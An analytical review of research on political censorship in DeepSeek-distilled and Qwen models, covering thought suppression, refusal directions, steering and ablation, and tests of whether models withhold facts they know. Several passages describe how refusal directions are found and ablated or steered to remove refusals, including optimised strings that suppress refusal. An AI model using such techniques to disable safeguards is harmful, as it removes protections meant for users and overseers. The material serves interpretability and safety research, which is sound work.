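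Two studies give good reason to expect the simple method to work well. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, had already shown in January that R1 would describe the Tiananmen protests once they wrote the start of its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues later used a similar approach on their 10,030 censored prompts and obtained both reasoning and a full answer for nearly 98 percent. Steering could still help to estimate how likely suppression is, adjust it gradually, or influence the text after the first token, but only a direct comparison would show whether this last use matters.

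Steering in the other direction, with a large positive λ, may produce many answers without reasoning but few refusals. When Rager and colleagues forced the 70B model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

Rager and colleagues nonetheless argue that skipping the reasoning makes refusal more likely. They compared the model's raw scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of the answer, and found that the difference was 3.43 times as large without reasoning as with it. This result supports their conclusion only if "Sorry" had the higher score in both cases. If "Okay" had the higher score, as one might expect for harmless questions, the same ratio would mean that skipping the reasoning made refusal less likely.

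### Whether DeepSeek trained the models to skip reasoning

Cyberey and Evans suggest that thought suppression "may have been introduced" in addition to ordinary refusals. The concentration on Chinese politics is hard to explain as an accident, and the answers often sound like official statements. Somebody almost certainly chose to train on such answers, but the empty reasoning block may not have been deliberate.

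A more ordinary explanation is that the training data included politically approved answers without reasoning. Some of the general samples that *DeepSeek-R1* describes came from the data for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a reasoning block. If those samples included the approved answers, the answers may have had no reasoning attached, and the distilled models would have learned to give them that way. V3 does give such answers. Naseh and colleagues found that it responded to 12.92 percent of their prompts with state-aligned text and refused another 0.48 percent.

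A small set of political answers without reasoning is enough to teach a model to censor and to skip its reasoning, and the skipping can spread to other topics. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning samples and added a few censored examples about Taiwan. With 30 of these examples, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to answer some science questions without reasoning, although none of the added examples concerned science.

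An empty block contains nothing unsafe, so R1's safety score may also have encouraged suppression in R1 itself, though not in the distilled models.

DeepSeek's own advice is also evidence that the empty reasoning wasn't designed deliberately. A company that relied on it to enforce censorship would have little reason to publish a one-line way to prevent it. In its notes, DeepSeek describes the behaviour as a performance problem and doesn't mention politics. This isn't conclusive, since the people who wrote the notes may not have known what the political training was meant to do. On the present evidence, the censored answers look deliberate, but the missing reasoning looks like a side effect.

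### Whether the models know what they withhold

Cyberey and Evans conclude from the steered answers that the model knows about topics it normally refuses to discuss. Here, knowing something means being able to produce it under other conditions. The Tiananmen example supports this conclusion, since a steering vector can hardly supply the details of a protest. But a few partly wrong answers show little about how much the model knows.

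Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, measured this more carefully in two Qwen3 models. They wrote 90 questions on 12 censored topics and compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might contain. The facts came from an uncensored OpenAI model, and a Google model checked them. They then collected ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

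The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26 percent of the facts without intervention and 73 percent after further training on general examples of honesty. None of those examples concerned the censored topics, which is strong evidence that the model already contained the facts it had left out. The models could also classify their own answers as true or false when the researchers presented them as another system's work, and the larger one, Qwen3-32B, did so almost as well as an uncensored model.

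Casademunt and colleagues tried other changes to the prompts, the sampling and the models themselves, and most of them increased honesty. Steering towards truthfulness was not among the most reliable methods, and no method removed all false statements. Allowing the models to reason made little difference to their honesty. The 8B model kept reasoning even when the researchers tried to switch reasoning off, so this comparison mainly concerns the 32B model. For Qwen3, at least, a lack of reasoning does not seem to be why the answers leave out facts.

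These results do not carry over directly to the distilled models. Casademunt and colleagues decided against using the distilled Llama 70B model because it stated far fewer falsehoods than R1. The original Llama's lack of censorship may explain this. The distilled Qwen models may differ, since they started from a Chinese model. Cyberey and Evans did not check their steered answers against a list of facts. When the 7B model gives a false account of 1971, it may still be censoring the truth or may never have learned it.

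## Whether political censorship and safety refusal share a direction

Cyberey and Evans fitted their refusal–compliance vector to harmful and harmless requests, and they handled political questions with a second vector. Yet they assume that censorship, in the broad sense used in *Steering the CensorShip*, lies along a single refusal–compliance line. If it does, one vector should control refusals about both bombs and Tiananmen.

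The experiments in "Steering the CensorShip" show that steering along one direction is enough to change how often a model refuses. They don't establish whether other directions could do the same, or whether political and safety refusals depend on the same direction.

Cyberey and Evans do not report the angle between the two vectors, which would be a natural first check for a shared direction, although some machine-written summaries of the paper call the vectors orthogonal (at right angles). Their published results for the two vectors also come from different models. Because each model arranges its activations in its own way, the angle would be informative only if they had fitted both vectors in the same model.

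### Several directions for refusal

Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it made the model answer harmful ones and left other answers nearly unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. In the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they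 found sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another. Any mixture of the directions in a set, without negative weights, also controlled refusal. The mixtures became less reliable as the number of directions increased, especially in small models.

Orthogonal directions can still affect each other because a model's layers are nonlinear. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two orthogonal refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore devised a stricter test, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. They found several refusal directions that passed, though those found later tended to control refusal less well. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

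This is strong evidence against a single refusal direction, but weaker evidence that models ordinarily use all of these directions. An optimiser adjusting thousands of numbers may find directions that affect the model's behaviour only when someone intervenes on them. Wollschläger and colleagues found strings of text that suppressed one of the independent directions and got the model to comply 36 percent of the time, but they had also optimised those strings for that purpose.

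*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal, including several kinds of safety refusal, requests that exceed the model's abilities, and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped considerably but were not the same. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The directions differed mainly in how they changed the wording of refusals. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human.

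The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models refused nearly everything at most of the published settings, which makes any two directions look alike. Ablation separated the categories better. In Gemma, ablating the direction for one category turned at most 14 percent of refusals in a shared test pool into answers, compared with 81 percent for a direction fitted to all 11 categories together. The different kinds of refusal therefore seem to have both a common component and separate ones. None of the 11 categories covers political censorship.

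### The angle between political and safety directions

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, measured the angle between the political and safety directions in five models. The political direction runs from the average of 24 control prompts to the average of 24 prompts about subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xi Jinping. The safety direction comes from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives the cosine between the two directions at three depths.

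| Model | Layers 4–6 | Layers 15–18 | Layers 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.93 | 0.51 | −0.07 |

The directions for political censorship and safety refusal are nearly at right angles in four of the models, including the distilled 7B model that Cyberey and Evans steered. The result for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, depends on the prompts. Its cosine at layer 6 was initially 0.93, which would make it an exception, but fell to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero, when Frank used 24 political prompts on a wider range of subjects. Small samples can also mislead. The estimate for Yi was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs.

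These cosines do not show whether the refusals share a direction, because Frank sorted the prompts by subject rather than by the model's response. The distilled DeepSeek model refused only about 4 percent of one set of 48 test prompts in English, so its political direction can hardly represent refusal and may represent little more than the topic. A model could represent Chinese politics and harm in orthogonal directions and still refuse both through the same mechanism.

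There is good behavioural evidence that political censorship and safety refusal have different triggers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political requests that differed only in the place they concerned. Models from Chinese developers refused more often when the place was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. Harm in the ordinary sense doesn't explain either pattern.

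The steps after the trigger are harder to establish. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the components that turn a recognised topic into a refusal, focusing on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from preceding tokens. In Qwen3-8B, one head in layer 17 seems to act as a gate. Disabling it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B have a similar arrangement at other locations.

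The gate is only a small part of the mechanism. Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests after Frank disabled the gate alone, but only 8 of 33 after an intervention on ten heads in several layers. The political evidence comes mainly from Qwen3-8B and the safety evidence from the other two models, so the resemblance is compatible with a shared mechanism but doesn't show that any one model uses the same heads for both kinds of refusal. Frank limits the conclusions to these three models.

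### What happens when the political direction is gone

Ablating a direction is a more direct test than measuring an angle, because it shows what the direction does. Frank reports that ablating the political direction removed censorship in all four models tested and produced accurate answers in three. The published counts are much less impressive. In a panel covering several models, with 32 responses per condition, human coders rated 15 responses accurate without intervention (46.9 percent) and 17 after ablation (53.1 percent).

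If partly accurate answers count as well, ablating the political direction raised the total from 20 to 24, and ablating the safety direction raised it to 25. The panel therefore provides no evidence that the political direction has special control over political answers, although with so few responses it could easily have missed a real difference.

With the same intervention, only 1 percent of Qwen3-8B's 96 responses were accurate, and 39 percent named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with the censorship. But the direction came from a contrast between topics, so removing it may simply have removed information about the topic.

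The intervention was also stronger than ordinary directional ablation. In Qwen3-8B, Frank subtracted the component along the direction 2 to 20 times, which reverses it and usually enlarges it. For example, subtracting a component of 3 units 8 times leaves −21. A change that large could spoil an answer by itself, but it can't be the whole explanation, because interventions on the safety direction produced no wrong events.

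After the safety direction was ablated in Qwen3-8B, 35 percent of the coded responses were still refusals, another 23 percent evaded the question, and none were fully accurate. These results don't support Frank's claim that the ablation removes political censorship, which would imply that the two kinds of refusal share some mechanism even though the cosine between their directions is near zero.

Qwen3-8B is a poor model for studying political refusal in general. In Frank's tests for *How Alignment Routes*, it refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen but only one of 112 on other political subjects. A direction fitted to its political refusals would therefore be largely specific to Tiananmen.

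### Removing political refusals selectively

García-Ferrero and colleagues at Multiverse Computing adapted Cyberey and Evans's method to try to remove political refusals from Qwen3 models without weakening safety refusals. Phrase matching failed on these models because they often deflect a question or recite the government's position, so the researchers instead used a language model to judge the answers and count such responses as refusals too. They also rescaled the weights of the sampled answers to add up to 1, so that a model that refuses in many different wordings can still get a score of 1.

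Their other change adjusts the weighted mean difference for how much the complying prompts vary among themselves:

- v = (Σ + cI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the weighted difference between the refusing and complying groups, Σ describes the spread of the complying group, and c is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If Δ is (3, 4) and the complying prompts have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, the result, ignoring c, is (3, 1). The second coordinate shrinks because a difference of 4 means less where the prompts vary widely.

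The table shows refusals on 340 politically sensitive prompts and on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, before and after steering. All the vectors come from the larger of two training sets, which includes mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation.

| Model | Method | Political refusals (%) | Safety refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 80B | Difference in means | 92.35 → 58.82 | 99 → 92 |
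| Qwen3, 80B | Weighted mean difference | 92.35 → 33.73 | 99 → 84 |
| Qwen3, 80B | Weighted, adjusted for spread | 92.35 → 23.82 | 99 → 99 |
| Qwen3, 4B, reasoning | Weighted, adjusted for spread | 81.47 → 34.71 | 98 → 78 |
| Qwen3, 4B, no reasoning | Weighted, adjusted for spread | 89.12 → 32.65 | 99 → 55 |

The table compares Cyberey and Evans's weighting with difference in means, a comparison missing from their preprint. Their weighting removed more political refusals here but also reduced safety more. But when García-Ferrero and colleagues fitted the vectors only to prompts about China, difference in means reduced political refusals to 33.24 percent, while the weighted version reduced them only to 55 percent. They suspect that the smaller set had too few borderline prompts to locate a neutral point.

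In the best result for the 80B model, most political refusals disappeared, and the model still refused all but one of the 100 harmful prompts. However, its accuracy on a set of engineering questions fell from 76.88 to 67.70 percent. García-Ferrero and colleagues had set a target of 30 to 40 percent for political refusals, because some of the political prompts call for insurrection or other serious crimes. The steered model refused only 23.82 percent, so it may be answering some requests that they think it should refuse. They measured refusals but not whether the new answers were true.

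They believe that the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately and that the small ones merge them. This may be right, but a single shared direction could produce the same result. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that projects above zero on that direction, and that political prompts lie at 2 and harmful ones at 6. Subtracting 3 from both leaves them at −1 and 3, so the model answers the political prompts and still refuses the harmful ones. The best setting for the 80B model is consistent with this explanation, since it applied only a small coefficient at 16 layers. Ruling the explanation out would require showing that stronger steering along the same vector still leaves safety refusals intact.

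Repositioning would have erased such a difference because it moves every prompt to the same point before steering. García-Ferrero and colleagues included repositioning as an option in an automatic search, which never selected it. The search favoured settings that changed the answers to ordinary prompts as little as possible, and repositioning shifts those prompts too. Cyberey and Evans introduced repositioning to protect answers that need no steering, so the search result is evidence against one of their main design choices, at least for this purpose.

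García-Ferrero and colleagues draw another conclusion that doesn't follow. They infer that refusal is spread over many dimensions instead of lying in a single direction because the ten largest coordinates of their vector account for only 1.9 percent of its total magnitude. A single direction can involve any number of coordinates. The arrow (3, 4) uses both of its coordinates and is still one direction, and rotating the axes would turn it into (5, 0). Evidence for several directions has to come from experiments like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, who found different directions that each control refusal.

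### Censorship without refusals

A vector fitted to refusals can represent only censorship that takes the form of refusal, and models may be moving away from refusing. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers that weren't refusals on a scale from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (pure government talking points).

| Model | Release | Refusals (%) | Average score |
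|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose and then disappeared, while the scores of the remaining answers rose to the top of the scale. The same models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western history, such as the Kent State shootings. Counting only refusals would make the 2026 models look uncensored.

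The trend is based on few questions, and 25 percent is only four refusals. The scores are also uncertain, because on a related task the Gemini judge labelled 45 percent of responses as political evasion, while a human labelled 16 percent. Still, Liu and colleagues also found that models shift from refusing to deflecting when the questions are in Chinese, and they warn that refusal rates alone are an incomplete measure of political control.

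Cyberey and Evans's refusal score usually treats a state-aligned answer as possible compliance, because such answers rarely contain any of the listed refusal phrases. Prompts that produce these answers can therefore end up in the complying group, and steering towards compliance might then make a model more likely to repeat the government's position. A judge model like the one García-Ferrero and colleagues use can catch these answers, but the vector then depends on what the judge classifies as propaganda. The thought suppression score avoids both problems, because the distilled models leave their reasoning empty before both refusals and state-aligned answers, but it works only for models that skip their reasoning when they censor.
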